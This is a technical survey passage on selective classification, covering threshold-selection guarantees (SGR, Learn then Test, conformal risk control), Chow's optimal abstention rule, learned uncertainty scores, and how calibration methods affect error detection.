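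Geifman and El-Yaniv warn in a footnote that a badly skewed score can leave the bound far from the target. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) overlooks this case and restates the theorem as if the risk were always within the target. A programmer can avoid this by storing the last threshold that passed and abstaining on every input if none did.

Binary search can also miss a good threshold. When one threshold fails, the search rules out every lower one on the assumption that they would fail too. Suppose the 2,500 most confident of 5,000 items include 40 evenly spread errors, and the next 2,000 include none. With a target of 2%, accepting 4,500 items would pass, with a bound of about 1.5%. But the search first tests the top 2,500, where the bound is 2.8%, and so moves to higher thresholds. These all fail as well, because smaller samples with the same error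 rate have higher bounds. The search therefore misses a threshold with 90% coverage because the ranking placed 40 errors above 2,000 correct predictions.

The guarantee also requires items drawn independently from the population on which the system will work. This condition fails if the new data are of a different kind or if the sampled items depend on each other. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) used a pool with an average of 4.74 language-model answers per problem, and errors on the same problem tended to occur together, with a correlation of 0.45. Treating such answers as independent overstates how much evidence they contain and makes the bound too low.

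Even when all of this holds, the bound is an average over accepted inputs, so the error rate for some kinds of input can exceed it. With a 1% error rate, half the accepted predictions could be certain and the other half could each have a 2% chance of error. Zhou and Wang set one threshold for a detector of AI-generated images, with the aim that at most 20% of accepted images would be fake. At that threshold, the share of fakes was at most 2% for the image generators BigGAN and GLIDE, but between 23% and 30% for Midjourney and VQDM.

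SGR estimates coverage from the sample but doesn't guarantee it. Later methods add a guarantee. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses an inequality that limits the estimation error at all thresholds simultaneously. With 5,000 items and a failure probability of 0.001, true coverage would be at most 2.6 percentage points below the observed figure at any threshold. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a single guarantee for selective risk, coverage and the system's overall usefulness.

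### Does the proof cover thresholds chosen from the same sample?

Choosing a threshold and estimating its error rate on the same data tends to make the estimate too low. Zhou and Wang measured this effect for the simplest rule, which takes the most permissive threshold whose observed error rate is within the limit. On synthetic data with 200 labelled items and a 5% limit, the true error rate exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials. When there are many thresholds, some have a low observed error rate by luck, and the rule tends to select those.

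SGR protects against this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of steps, $k$. For a single step, the proof treats the accepted items as independent draws from the accepted region, so the number of errors is binomial and the bound fails with probability below $\delta/k$. The $k$ failure probabilities add up to less than $\delta$ for the whole search.

The single-step argument is sound for a threshold fixed before seeing the sample. SGR takes its thresholds from the sample, which has two effects, one of them harmless. Each threshold is the score of a sampled item, say the 1,000th most confident. Given that score, the 999 items above it are still independent draws from the region above it. Only the boundary item is not, and one item in a thousand hardly changes the bound.

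The serious problem is that the labels determine which threshold is tested next. With 5,000 items, the second step accepts 3,750 if the first step passed and 1,250 if it failed. The bound could therefore fail at either of two thresholds in step two, and at any of thousands by the last step. The proof sketch allows for 13 thresholds and applies a result about a fixed classifier to each, without accounting for how the labels affect which thresholds are chosen. This is a gap in the proof, but it doesn't show that the theorem is false.

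Part of the guarantee still holds if the candidate thresholds are fixed beforehand and the true selective risk never rises as the threshold rises. Call a threshold bad if its true risk exceeds the target, so that all the bad thresholds lie below all the good ones. If the search fails a good threshold, it moves upwards, where all the thresholds are good. So before it first makes the mistake of passing a bad threshold, it must have passed every good threshold and failed every bad one it tested. The sequence of thresholds leading to a first mistake is therefore the same for every sample. This sequence contains at most $k$ thresholds, so the probability of a mistake is below $k \times \delta/k = \delta$.

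This preserves the guarantee about the target, but only by assuming that the score ranks well enough for risk to fall steadily as coverage falls, an assumption Geifman and El-Yaniv had set out to avoid. Without it, the safe course is to divide $\delta$ by the number of candidate thresholds instead of the number of steps. Zhou and Wang do this, and they saw no violations in 2,700 synthetic runs with corrected bounds, but coverage was much lower. With a 5% limit and a detector that was wrong on 10% of all items, the binomial bound allowed an average coverage of 0.8%, whereas the uncorrected rule had accepted 85%.

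Researchers still use the original search. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra. It states the binomial bound for a fixed threshold and then runs the binary search with $\delta/k$. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses the same version of SGR as one of its two reference rules.

### Fixing the candidates first

The other reference rule avoids the gap. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. They fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data, the labelled sample used to choose among them. For each candidate, they test the hypothesis that its true risk exceeds the limit $\alpha$. The p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the risk were exactly $\alpha$, and a small p-value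 certifies the threshold. When each prediction is either right or wrong, this is the same as checking whether the Clopper–Pearson bound is within $\alpha$.

The method differs from SGR in how it allocates the failure probability. The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ equally among all candidates and lets the user pick any certified threshold for any reason. Fixed-sequence testing tests the candidates in a preset order, usually from the strictest threshold to the most permissive, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full $\delta$ because the procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. A poor ranking makes the procedure stop sooner but doesn't weaken this guarantee.

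The table compares the bounds when no accepted item is an error, with 5,000 labelled items and $\delta = 0.001$. The third row gives the bound when the sample is split, with one half used to choose a threshold and the other to certify it.

| Way of choosing the threshold | Accepted items | Failure probability per test | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.69% |
| SGR, 13 steps | 1,000 | 0.000077 | 0.94% |
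| Split sample | 500 | 0.001 | 1.37% |
| Bonferroni, 5,000 candidates | 1,000 | 0.0000002 | 1.53% |

Fixed-sequence testing has the lowest bound here, but it can stop before it reaches a useful threshold. At a 1% limit, a threshold that accepts fewer than 688 items fails the test even if all of them are classified correctly, so a sequence that starts with such a threshold certifies nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this in their ImageNet experiment by dropping thresholds that accept fewer than 25 of 5,000 calibration images, which is enough for their lenient limit of 15% and $\delta = 0.1$.

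The system in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) suppresses intensive care alarms that it judges to be false. In 15 of 18 runs, the first threshold in the sequence suppressed no alarms, which makes the bound 100% by definition. An earlier version that used fixed-sequence testing certified none of 45 combinations of data split and error limit.

The fixed sequence does better elsewhere. In 300 trials with language-model answers, *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* found that Bonferroni certified nothing, while two preset orders certified a rule in only 23 and 22 of them. *I-CALM* (2026), also on abstention by language models, starts the sequence from several preset points and divides $\delta$ among them, so a bad first threshold affects only one of the sequences.

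Most of the recent work uses a short list of candidate thresholds. *SIFT* (2026) cites the 2017 paper for its guarantee, but divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates, $K$. *ShiftGuard* fixes its candidates before using any calibration labels and makes its bounds hold for every combination of score, threshold and sample size at once, so the user can also choose the score after seeing the results. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves one guarantee for a fixed list and another for a split sample. The second needs no correction, but it holds only if the two halves are kept strictly separate.

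### Guarantees that hold on average

Another family of methods limits the loss on average instead of with high probability. One of these, conformal risk control, chooses a setting so that the expected loss, averaged over both the calibration sample and the next input, is at most $\alpha$. A particular calibration sample may still lead to a threshold whose expected loss exceeds $\alpha$, as long as the average over calibration samples does not. Allowing this usually lets the system answer more often.

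The original method requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. Selective risk does not behave like this. Keeping it within $\alpha$ is equivalent to

$$E[(\text{error} - \alpha) \times \text{accepted}] \leq 0,$$

where both variables are 0 or 1. Each extra correct prediction lowers the total by $\alpha$, and each extra error raises it by $1 - \alpha$. *LEC* (2025) uses this form to pick the most permissive threshold that passes a test on the calibration sample, and states an average guarantee for the result. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed an exact counterexample in which the rule exceeds its limit.

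For example, suppose there are ten calibration items, the error limit is 10% ($\alpha = 0.1$), and the classifier is wrong 20% of the time whatever its score. As Wang and colleagues describe the rule, the number of errors minus $\alpha$ times the number of accepted items must be at most −1. This holds only if all ten predictions are right, which happens in 11% of samples. The system answers new inputs only after drawing such a sample, so over many repetitions 20% of accepted predictions are errors, twice the limit.

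No threshold meets the limit in this example, so any rule that ever selects one would fail. *Learn then Test* is still correct, because it guarantees only that it will accept a bad threshold in at most a share $\delta$ of calibration samples. But every certificate it issued here would be false, so $\delta$ does not bound the probability that a certificate is false once it has been issued.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) relates the average guarantee to stability, meaning how little the chosen threshold moves when one item is removed from the sample. A good ranking improves stability because the error rate among accepted items then crosses the limit clearly and only once. If the error rate stays close to the limit, removing one item can shift the threshold a long way. In an ImageNet test with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, the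 uncorrected method fell slightly short of the target. A version with a correction of 0.006 slightly exceeded it, and *Learn then Test* was much more conservative than either. The correction was estimated by resampling the calibration data, but Angelopoulos does not prove that such estimates are reliable and leaves this to future work.

Wang and colleagues add that slack in the average loss must be divided by coverage to convert it to slack in the error rate among accepted predictions. A slack of 0.006 becomes 0.6 percentage points if the system answers every question, but 3 points if it answers a fifth of them. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds as the calibration sample grows without limit, and warns against treating it as a finite-sample guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a guarantee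 for finite samples, with an allowance that grows slowly with the number of candidate thresholds and shrinks as the sample grows.

Wang and colleagues' proposed repair starts the search at a threshold already known to be safe, which they call an anchor, and limits how many items beyond it the search can go. Suppose the error limit is 10% and the anchor accepts 40% of inputs with a 5% error rate. Its margin is $0.4 \times (0.10 - 0.05) = 0.02$. With 999 calibration items, the tighter of their two formulas lets the search go 20 items further, adding at most about two percentage points of coverage. They report useful gains over the anchor on three question-answering datasets, but little room to expand when the margin is small.

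## The decision-theoretic view: the score should give the probability of error

The methods above start from a limit on the error rate, whereas decision theory starts from the loss assigned to each outcome. Suppose the loss is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer, and 0.2 for an abstention, because a person has to look at the case. If the top class has a true probability of $p$, answering has an expected loss of $1-p$, while abstaining has a loss of 0.2 whatever the true class is. Answering has the lower expected loss when $1-p$ is below 0.2, so the system should answer only if $p$ is at least 0.8. This is the optimum rule from Chow's 1970 paper. On this view, a score should estimate the probability of error, because the system has to compare that probability with the loss for abstaining.

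### Chow's rule

Franc and colleagues state the rule for any loss. The conditional risk of a classifier $f$ at an input $x$ is its expected loss there:

$$r(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ell(y, f(x)),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the true probability of class $y$. If every error costs 1, this is the probability that the prediction is wrong. With an abstention cost of $\varepsilon$, the system should answer when $r(x) < \varepsilon$ and abstain when $r(x) > \varepsilon$. At equality both choices cost the same.

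The system's average loss is an average over inputs, where each input $x$ contributes $r(x)$ if the system answers and $\varepsilon$ if it abstains. The choice at one input doesn't affect the loss at any other, so choosing the smaller of the two at every input minimizes the average. For the same reason, the classifier should predict the class with the lowest expected loss at each input, which makes it a Bayes classifier.

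A high abstention cost can make abstaining worthless. With two classes and equal error costs, the more probable class has a probability of at least 0.5, so the conditional risk of the Bayes classifier never exceeds 0.5. If an abstention costs more than half as much as an error, the best system always answers.

When some errors are worse than others, the prediction most likely to be right may not be the safest one to accept. Suppose missing an illness has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. For a patient with an 8% chance of being ill, "healthy" has an expected loss of 0.8 and "ill" has one of 0.92, so the Bayes classifier predicts "healthy" with a conditional risk of 0.8. For a patient with a 60% chance, it predicts "ill" with a conditional risk of 0.4. If a referral has a loss of 0.5, the system should refer the first patient and accept the prediction for the second, even though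 the first prediction is 92% likely to be right and the second only 60%. Thresholding the largest class probability would therefore rank the two predictions in the wrong order.

### Three problems with one solution

Users who can't assign a loss to abstaining may instead fix the selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's, a threshold on conditional risk, with a random choice where needed for inputs exactly at the threshold.

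Consider a classifier whose inputs fall into four groups:

| Group | Share of inputs | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2% |
| B | 30% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 50% |

The three problems then have these solutions:

| Aim | Setting | Inputs accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize cost | Abstention costs 0.2 | A and B | 70% | 5.4% |
| Maximize coverage | Selective risk at most 10% | A, B and 80% of C | 86% | 10% |
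| Minimize selective risk | Coverage at least 80% | A, B and half of C | 80% | 8.5% |

An exchange argument shows why a system has to accept inputs in order of conditional risk, lowest first. If it accepted some inputs from C while rejecting the same number from B, swapping them would reduce errors without changing coverage. No such swap can improve a rule that follows this order.

The threshold on conditional risk is usually higher than the limit on selective risk. In the second problem the limit is 10%, but the system accepts predictions with a 30% chance of error because the lower error rates in groups A and B keep the average within the limit. A user who wants every accepted prediction to have at most a 10% chance of error needs a threshold of 10%, and gets only 70% coverage.

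Each setting in one problem also has an equivalent in the other two. Any abstention cost between 0.1 and 0.3 leads to accepting exactly A and B, and at 0.3 it makes no difference how much of C the system accepts. But finding the equivalent cost requires knowing the distribution, which nobody does in practice. The theorem is about the best rules in principle and doesn't imply that the three problems are equally easy to solve from data.

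Franc and colleagues show that the Bayes classifier is the best classifier in all three problems. They also show that, for any other fixed classifier, the best selection rule still thresholds that classifier's conditional risk. The second result matters more in practice because a trained network is rarely a Bayes classifier.

### A score that keeps the order

The solutions use conditional risk only to order the inputs. Franc and colleagues therefore call $s$ a proper uncertainty score if, for every pair of inputs,

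$$r(x) < r(x') \implies s(x) < s(x').$$

Conditional risk is a proper uncertainty score, and so is any strictly increasing function of it. A proper score must order inputs by risk only when their risks differ, so it may give different values to inputs with the same risk. For example, a score that splits group C arbitrarily is still proper, and it lets a threshold accept 80% of the group without a random draw.

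The usual uncertainty score is one minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP). With equal error costs, it equals the conditional risk if the network's softmax outputs are the true class probabilities. This condition is sufficient for ranking inputs by risk but not necessary, because distorted probabilities can still give the right order.

Franc and colleagues give two ways to learn a score for an already trained classifier. Both need only labelled examples and the classifier's predictions on them.

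In loss regression, a model learns to predict the classifier's loss by minimizing the squared difference between $s(x_i)$ and $\ell(y_i, f(x_i))$. If the loss is 0 or 1, the expected squared difference at an input is

$$r(x)\,(1 - r(x)) + (s(x) - r(x))^2.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $s$, and the second is zero only when $s(x) = r(x)$. Regression therefore recovers the conditional risk, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

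The second method aims only for the order. Its loss, SELE (short for "selective classifier learning"), is

$$\text{SELE}(s) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i} \ell_i\,N_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $N_i$ counts the examples whose uncertainty is at least $s(x_i)$. Each error adds as many points as there are examples with at least its uncertainty, including itself. In the ten-prediction example, the errors rank 3rd, 8th and 10th in confidence, so they add 8, 3 and 1 points and SELE is 12/100, or 0.12. The selective risk averaged over all ten coverages, known as the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), is 0.187. Franc and colleagues prove that when all scores differ, the AURC is at least SELE and less than twice SELE, so a low value of one keeps the other low.

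SELE is hard to minimize because it changes in jumps as examples swap places in the uncertainty ranking. The method replaces the count $N_i$ with the sum over all $j$ of $\log(1 + e^{s(x_j) - s(x_i)})$, a smooth function that is small when the error $x_i$ has much higher uncertainty than $x_j$ and grows steadily as the uncertainty of $x_i$ falls below that of $x_j$. Comparing all pairs is slow for large samples, so training splits the examples into batches of about 500 and compares pairs only within each batch.

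In experiments on 11 classification datasets, Franc and colleagues learned linear scores for logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs class probabilities. The table gives the AURC for three of the datasets and the average rank over all 11, where 1 is best. The ranking also included a fourth score, whose average rank was 2.36.

| Score | Average rank | Covtype | Pendigit | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
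| Largest class probability | 2.73 | 16.49% | 0.69% | 0.59% |
| SELE | 1.36 | 17.58% | 1.55% | 0.26% |
| Loss regression | 3.55 | 17.62% | 1.97% | 1.24% |

SELE had the lowest AURC on nine of the eleven datasets, and the largest class probability had the lowest on the other two. Loss regression learns more in theory but came last on average, probably because a linear function fits a probability between 0 and 1 badly. Regression penalises every error in value, whereas SELE penalises only errors in the order. The comparison somewhat favours the learned scores, because they used additional labelled examples that the logistic regression was not trained on.

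The same methods work when errors vary in size. For a program that marks 68 points on a face, the loss is the average distance between the marked and true positions. The face detector's output, the usual substitute for a confidence score, had an AURC of 3.5 on this loss, compared with 2.8 for regression and 2.6 for SELE.

### When the order is enough

If labelled data are available for tuning the threshold, only the order of the scores matters in this view, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's. SGR searches for a threshold that meets an error limit. A user with known costs can instead try each threshold on a labelled sample and keep the one with the lowest average cost.

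When the threshold is computed directly from the costs, the score must give the probability of error as well as rank the predictions correctly. Suppose an error costs 1 and abstaining costs 0.2, so Chow's threshold is 0.8, and predictions with an MSP of 0.85 are right only 70% of the time. Applying the threshold to the raw MSP accepts these predictions at an average cost of 0.3 each, which is more than the cost of abstaining. The ranking may still be perfect, with the right threshold at, say, 0.93, but that threshold can't be determined from the ranking alone.

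Having the actual probability of error matters most when costs differ from case to case. If checking a loan application by hand costs 200 dollars and a wrong decision costs 10,000, the bank should check every application with more than a 2% chance of error. For a smaller loan, where a wrong decision costs 1,000, the threshold is 20%. A single tuned threshold can't suit both loans, but the bank can compare a probability of error with the threshold for each loan.

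If a score is calibrated, accepting a prediction with score $t$ has an expected loss of $1 - t$, so Chow's threshold gives the best decisions possible from the score alone. But $1 - t$ can be far from the conditional risk of an individual prediction, because calibration only constrains the average error among predictions with the same score. Predictions with a score of 0.8 could each have a 20% chance of error, or 80% of them could be certainly right and the rest certainly wrong.

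### Two models of the stock market

*What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) illustrates the difference with two imaginary models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong.

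| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.40 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The AUROC is the probability that a random correct prediction gets higher confidence than a random error. Model B's score separates every error from every correct prediction even though the model is badly calibrated, while Model A is perfectly calibrated but its score cannot separate any of them.

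Galil and colleagues regard B as superior because an investor who acts only when its confidence is 0.6 never loses. They point out that neither the calibration error nor the AURC reflects this. With Chow's costs of 1 for an error and $\varepsilon$ for an abstention, B costs $0.6\varepsilon$ per stock at the right threshold, while A costs 0.05 if it always answers. B is therefore cheaper only if abstaining costs less than a twelfth as much as an error. An investor who loses nothing by skipping a stock should choose B, but at the earlier abstention cost of 0.2, B costs 0.12 per stock and A is the better choice.

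Recalibration would help only model B. Changing B's scores from 0.6 to 1 and from 0.4 to 0 makes them perfectly calibrated without changing their order, and Chow's threshold then works. Without this change, a threshold of 0.8 would reject all of B's predictions. Model A is already calibrated, and recalibration could not improve it because any function of a constant score is constant.

### What recalibration can change

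A strictly increasing recalibration preserves the ranking, but some common methods are only weakly increasing. Histogram binning sorts scores into intervals and gives every prediction in an interval the same new score, which creates ties. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) at one point group it with order-preserving methods but later advise against it because it destroys the order within each interval.

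Temperature scaling can go further and reorder inputs if there are more than two classes. If $T$ is the temperature and $d_j$ is the gap between the largest logit and the logit of class $j$, the MSP becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-d_j/T}},$$

where the sum runs over the other classes. Two inputs with three classes each show the effect:

| Logits | MSP at $T = 1$ | MSP at $T = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
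| 2, 1, −10 | 0.73 | 0.982 |
| 1.3, 0, 0 | 0.65 | 0.989 |

The first input has one close competing class, with a logit 1 below the top logit, and the second has two, each with a logit 1.3 below the top. At a temperature of 1, the second input's two competing classes together have more probability than the first input's one. As the temperature falls, the closest competing class dominates the sum, and the ranking approaches the ranking by the gap between the top two logits. The order of the two inputs switches at a temperature of about 0.43.

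In the example, the two scores are equal at only one temperature, but the order is reversed at every temperature below it. Rabanser and Papernot therefore make a mistake when they argue that such swaps affect only a "vanishingly small" subset of inputs on the grounds that two inputs have equal scores only at isolated temperatures. Experiments are needed to find out how many pairs of real inputs change places and whether the changes help.

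Experimental results on whether temperature scaling helps detect errors seem to conflict. Galil and colleagues applied it to 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers and found that it improved the AUROC of most of them, often greatly. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that a temperature fitted on validation data made errors slightly harder to detect, and that even one fitted on the test set brought only a negligible improvement. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100 and found that temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left selective classification almost unchanged.

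The fitted temperature probably explains much of the disagreement. Galil and colleagues report that models with temperatures below 1 tended to improve and those with temperatures above 1 tended to get worse. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, which is the correction an overconfident network needs. Zhu and colleagues describe modern networks as generally overconfident. So temperature scaling may improve the ranking for underconfident networks, but have little effect or make it slightly worse for overconfident ones. Fitting the temperature takes very little compute, but its effect on ranking should be checked on labelled data before anyone relies on it.

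### Calibration methods that make errors harder to find

Other methods calibrate a network by changing how it trains, and these can harm error detection much more. Zhu and colleagues trained networks with several of them. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently and correctly. Label smoothing lowers the true class's training target slightly below 1 and shares the difference among all the classes. The table gives results for ResNet110, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10.

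| Training | AUROC | AURC | Errors accepted along with 95% of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 0.99% | 45.0% |
| Focal loss | 90.7% | 1.07% | 45.9% |
| Mixup | 86.9% | 1.51% | 41.2% |
| Label smoothing | 81.9% | 2.45% | 44.8% |

Mixup cut the expected calibration error from 4.1% to 3.0% and focal loss cut it to 1.6%, but neither improved the AUROC. Label smoothing more than doubled the average selective risk (AURC), raising it by about 1.5 percentage points. The paper's text calls its AURC increases "percentages", including the 14.56 for label smoothing, but the figures are in thousandths.

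The last column shows that when the system accepts nearly all the correct predictions, label smoothing and mixup let through no more errors than ordinary training does. Their higher AURC must therefore come from stricter thresholds, where confident errors are mixed in with confident correct predictions. This would do the most harm to someone who wants to automate only the safest cases.

Label smoothing has this effect because it limits how much higher an easy example can score than a harder one. With ten classes and a typical smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. A network matches these targets when its top logit is $\ln 91 \approx 4.5$ above the rest. Ordinary training keeps rewarding larger gaps, so clear images can score far higher than doubtful ones. Label smoothing penalizes any gap above 4.5, so easy and moderately hard images end up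 with similar confidence. An error with that same confidence can't be distinguished from them by its score. Zhu and colleagues found that label smoothing lowered ResNet110's confidence in its correct predictions and made their scores overlap more with those of its errors.

The harm is smaller on CIFAR-100, where label smoothing reduced ResNet110's AUROC from 85.0% to 82.9%. Mixup raised the part of a Wide ResNet's AURC that reflects ranking from 3.02% to 3.20% there, although the total AURC fell from 5.20% to 5.05% because the network became more accurate. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about popular calibration methods and extends it to methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs.

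Calibration and error detection are compatible in principle, since a score of 1 for every correct prediction and 0 for every error would be perfect for both. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the two goals conflict because the calibration error is lowest when correct and wrong predictions are mixed in the right proportions, while detecting errors requires separating them. Their own remedy improved both by training the network towards "flat minima", settings of the weights where small changes barely affect the loss. On ResNet110, it raised the AUROC from 90.8% to 93.8% and cut the calibration error from 4.1% to 0.5%.

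### The gap to an ideal selective classifier

Rabanser and Papernot ask why a real selective classifier falls short of the best possible accuracy-coverage curve. They compare it with an oracle that accepts every correct prediction before any error. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, the oracle's accuracy on accepted inputs is 100% at any coverage up to $a$, and $a/c$ at a higher coverage $c$. The gap is the oracle's accuracy minus the classifier's at the same coverage. In the ten-prediction example, the gap at 70% coverage is 14 percentage points, because one of the seven accepted predictions is wrong. At 90% it is zero, because the one rejected prediction is an error.

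They attribute the gap to five sources:

- **Noise:** some inputs don't determine their class, so even the best classifier makes errors on them.
- **Approximation:** the network falls short of the best classifier.
- **Ranking:** the score puts inputs in a different order from conditional risk.
- **Statistical error:** a finite test set gives imprecise estimates.
- **Everything else:** training may stop short of the best weights, or the data may change after training.

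The theorem states that the gap is at most the sum of these terms, but the printed formula is wrong. For two classes, it measures approximation error as the difference between the probability that the classifier is right and the probability of class 1. If class 1 has a probability of 0.4 at every input and the classifier always predicts class 1, then at 40% coverage the oracle is 100% accurate and the classifier is 40% accurate, so the gap is 60 points. The noise term is 40 points, and the approximation and ranking terms are both zero, so the bound fails even with unlimited data.

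The formula holds if we instead compare the classifier with the best possible prediction, because the approximation term in this example becomes 20 points. But the noise and approximation terms then always add up to the selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap. The inequality therefore holds whatever the ranking term is, so we learn little from it about how much of the gap comes from ranking.

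A simpler split divides the gap exactly into two parts. The first would remain even if the score ranked inputs perfectly by conditional risk, and the second comes from the score's ranking mistakes. In the four-group example at 80% coverage, the oracle would make no errors, since the classifier is right on 85.2% of inputs. The best possible ranking by conditional risk has a selective risk of 8.5%, while a score that accepts all of A and C and two-thirds of B has a risk of 11%. A better score could therefore remove only 2.5 points of the 11-point gap. Removing the rest would require a better classifier or more informative inputs.

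The experiments are better evidence for the list of sources than the theorem is. Rabanser and Papernot found smaller gaps for more powerful networks on CIFAR-100 and on a dataset of car photographs, and lower curves for images whose labels people disagreed about. The sources also interact, because a more powerful network usually ranks its predictions better.

They also describe a test for ranking errors that resembles loss regression. An auxiliary model predicts, from the input or the network's internal features, whether each prediction is right. If it does better than the network's own confidence, the confidence is missing information that could improve the ranking. If no such model does better, there is little left to gain from a new score. In their CIFAR-100 comparison, self-adaptive training narrowed the gap slightly, and averaging the outputs of five independently trained networks narrowed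 it most. Averaging reorders the predictions using differences between the networks, which recalibrating a single network's MSP could not recover.

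## Uncertainty as spread: entropy, dropout and ensembles

Since the MSP is one number from one network, many researchers compute uncertainty from the whole predicted distribution, or from how much several plausible models differ. The best argument for doing so is that it can separate noise in the data from uncertainty about which model is right.

### Entropy and the Gini measure

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

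$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

A class with zero probability adds nothing to the sum. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero if one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, if all $K$ classes are equally probable. The usual reason for treating entropy as a measure of uncertainty, given in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), is that a uniform distribution means having no idea which class is right, so a distribution closer to uniform should count as more uncertain.

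The Gini measure is

$$G(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

the probability that two labels drawn at random from the predicted distribution differ. Rel-U reduces to it when every pair of different classes has a weight of 1. Both measures are uncertainty functions.

*DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) uses the Gini measure to detect errors. The ideal score is again the true probability of error, but this can't be observed, so the paper looks for a substitute that needs only the softmax outputs. If $g$ is the sum of the squared probabilities, the first version of DOCTOR rejects a prediction when $1 - g > \gamma g$, or equivalently when the Gini measure exceeds $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$. The second version replaces the Gini measure with one minus the MSP, so it ranks inputs exactly as the MSP does.

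A bound on the probability of error supports the Gini version. If the softmax outputs are the true class probabilities, the probability of error lies between $1 - \sqrt{g}$ and $1 - g$. The bound widens as the outputs depart from the true probabilities.

### More spread, fewer errors

Consider two predictions over four classes:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 |
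| MSP (high suggests correct) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Entropy in nats (high suggests wrong) | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Gini measure (high suggests wrong) | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Chance of error if the probabilities are true | 50% | 45% |

The MSP ranks B as more trustworthy, while entropy and the Gini measure rank A higher. If the probabilities are accurate, the MSP's ranking is correct, because B is wrong less often. The chance of error depends only on the probability of the chosen class. Dividing the other 45% among three classes instead of giving it to one raises the entropy but not the chance of error.

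DOCTOR's bound puts the chance of error between 29% and 50% for A and between 39% and 63% for B. These ranges overlap, so either A or B could be more likely to be wrong. The two versions of DOCTOR can make opposite decisions. With $\gamma = 1.2$, the Gini version rejects values above 0.545, so it accepts A and rejects B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the MSP version rejects estimated error probabilities above 0.474, so it rejects A and accepts B.

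Entropy is still informative, because its exponential is an effective number of candidate classes, which is 2 for A and about 3.3 for B. A doctor who has to rule out the alternatives one by one may well find A the easier case.

With two classes the disagreement disappears. If the top class has probability $p \geq 0.5$, the three uncertainty functions are

$$1-p, \qquad 2p(1-p), \qquad -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

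The derivatives of the second and third functions, $2 - 4p$ and $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, are negative for every $p$ between 0.5 and 1, so all three functions fall as $p$ rises and rank inputs identically. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, add that the choice of function may matter little on datasets such as CIFAR-10, where the doubt usually concerns only a few of the ten classes.

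### Disagreement between models

Entropy and the Gini measure describe one predicted distribution, so they cannot show whether another network, trained equally well on the same data, would have predicted something different. There are two common ways to find out.

Monte Carlo dropout compares repeated runs of one trained network. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gave this method a theoretical basis by showing that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which produces a probability distribution over models instead of a single model. Each run then acts as a sample from the models that are plausible given the data. Deep ensembles train several networks separately and average their outputs. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed them as a simpler alternative to Bayesian methods.

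Either way, the result is $M$ distributions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ for each input, with average $\bar p$. The usual decomposition is

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p^{(m)})}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

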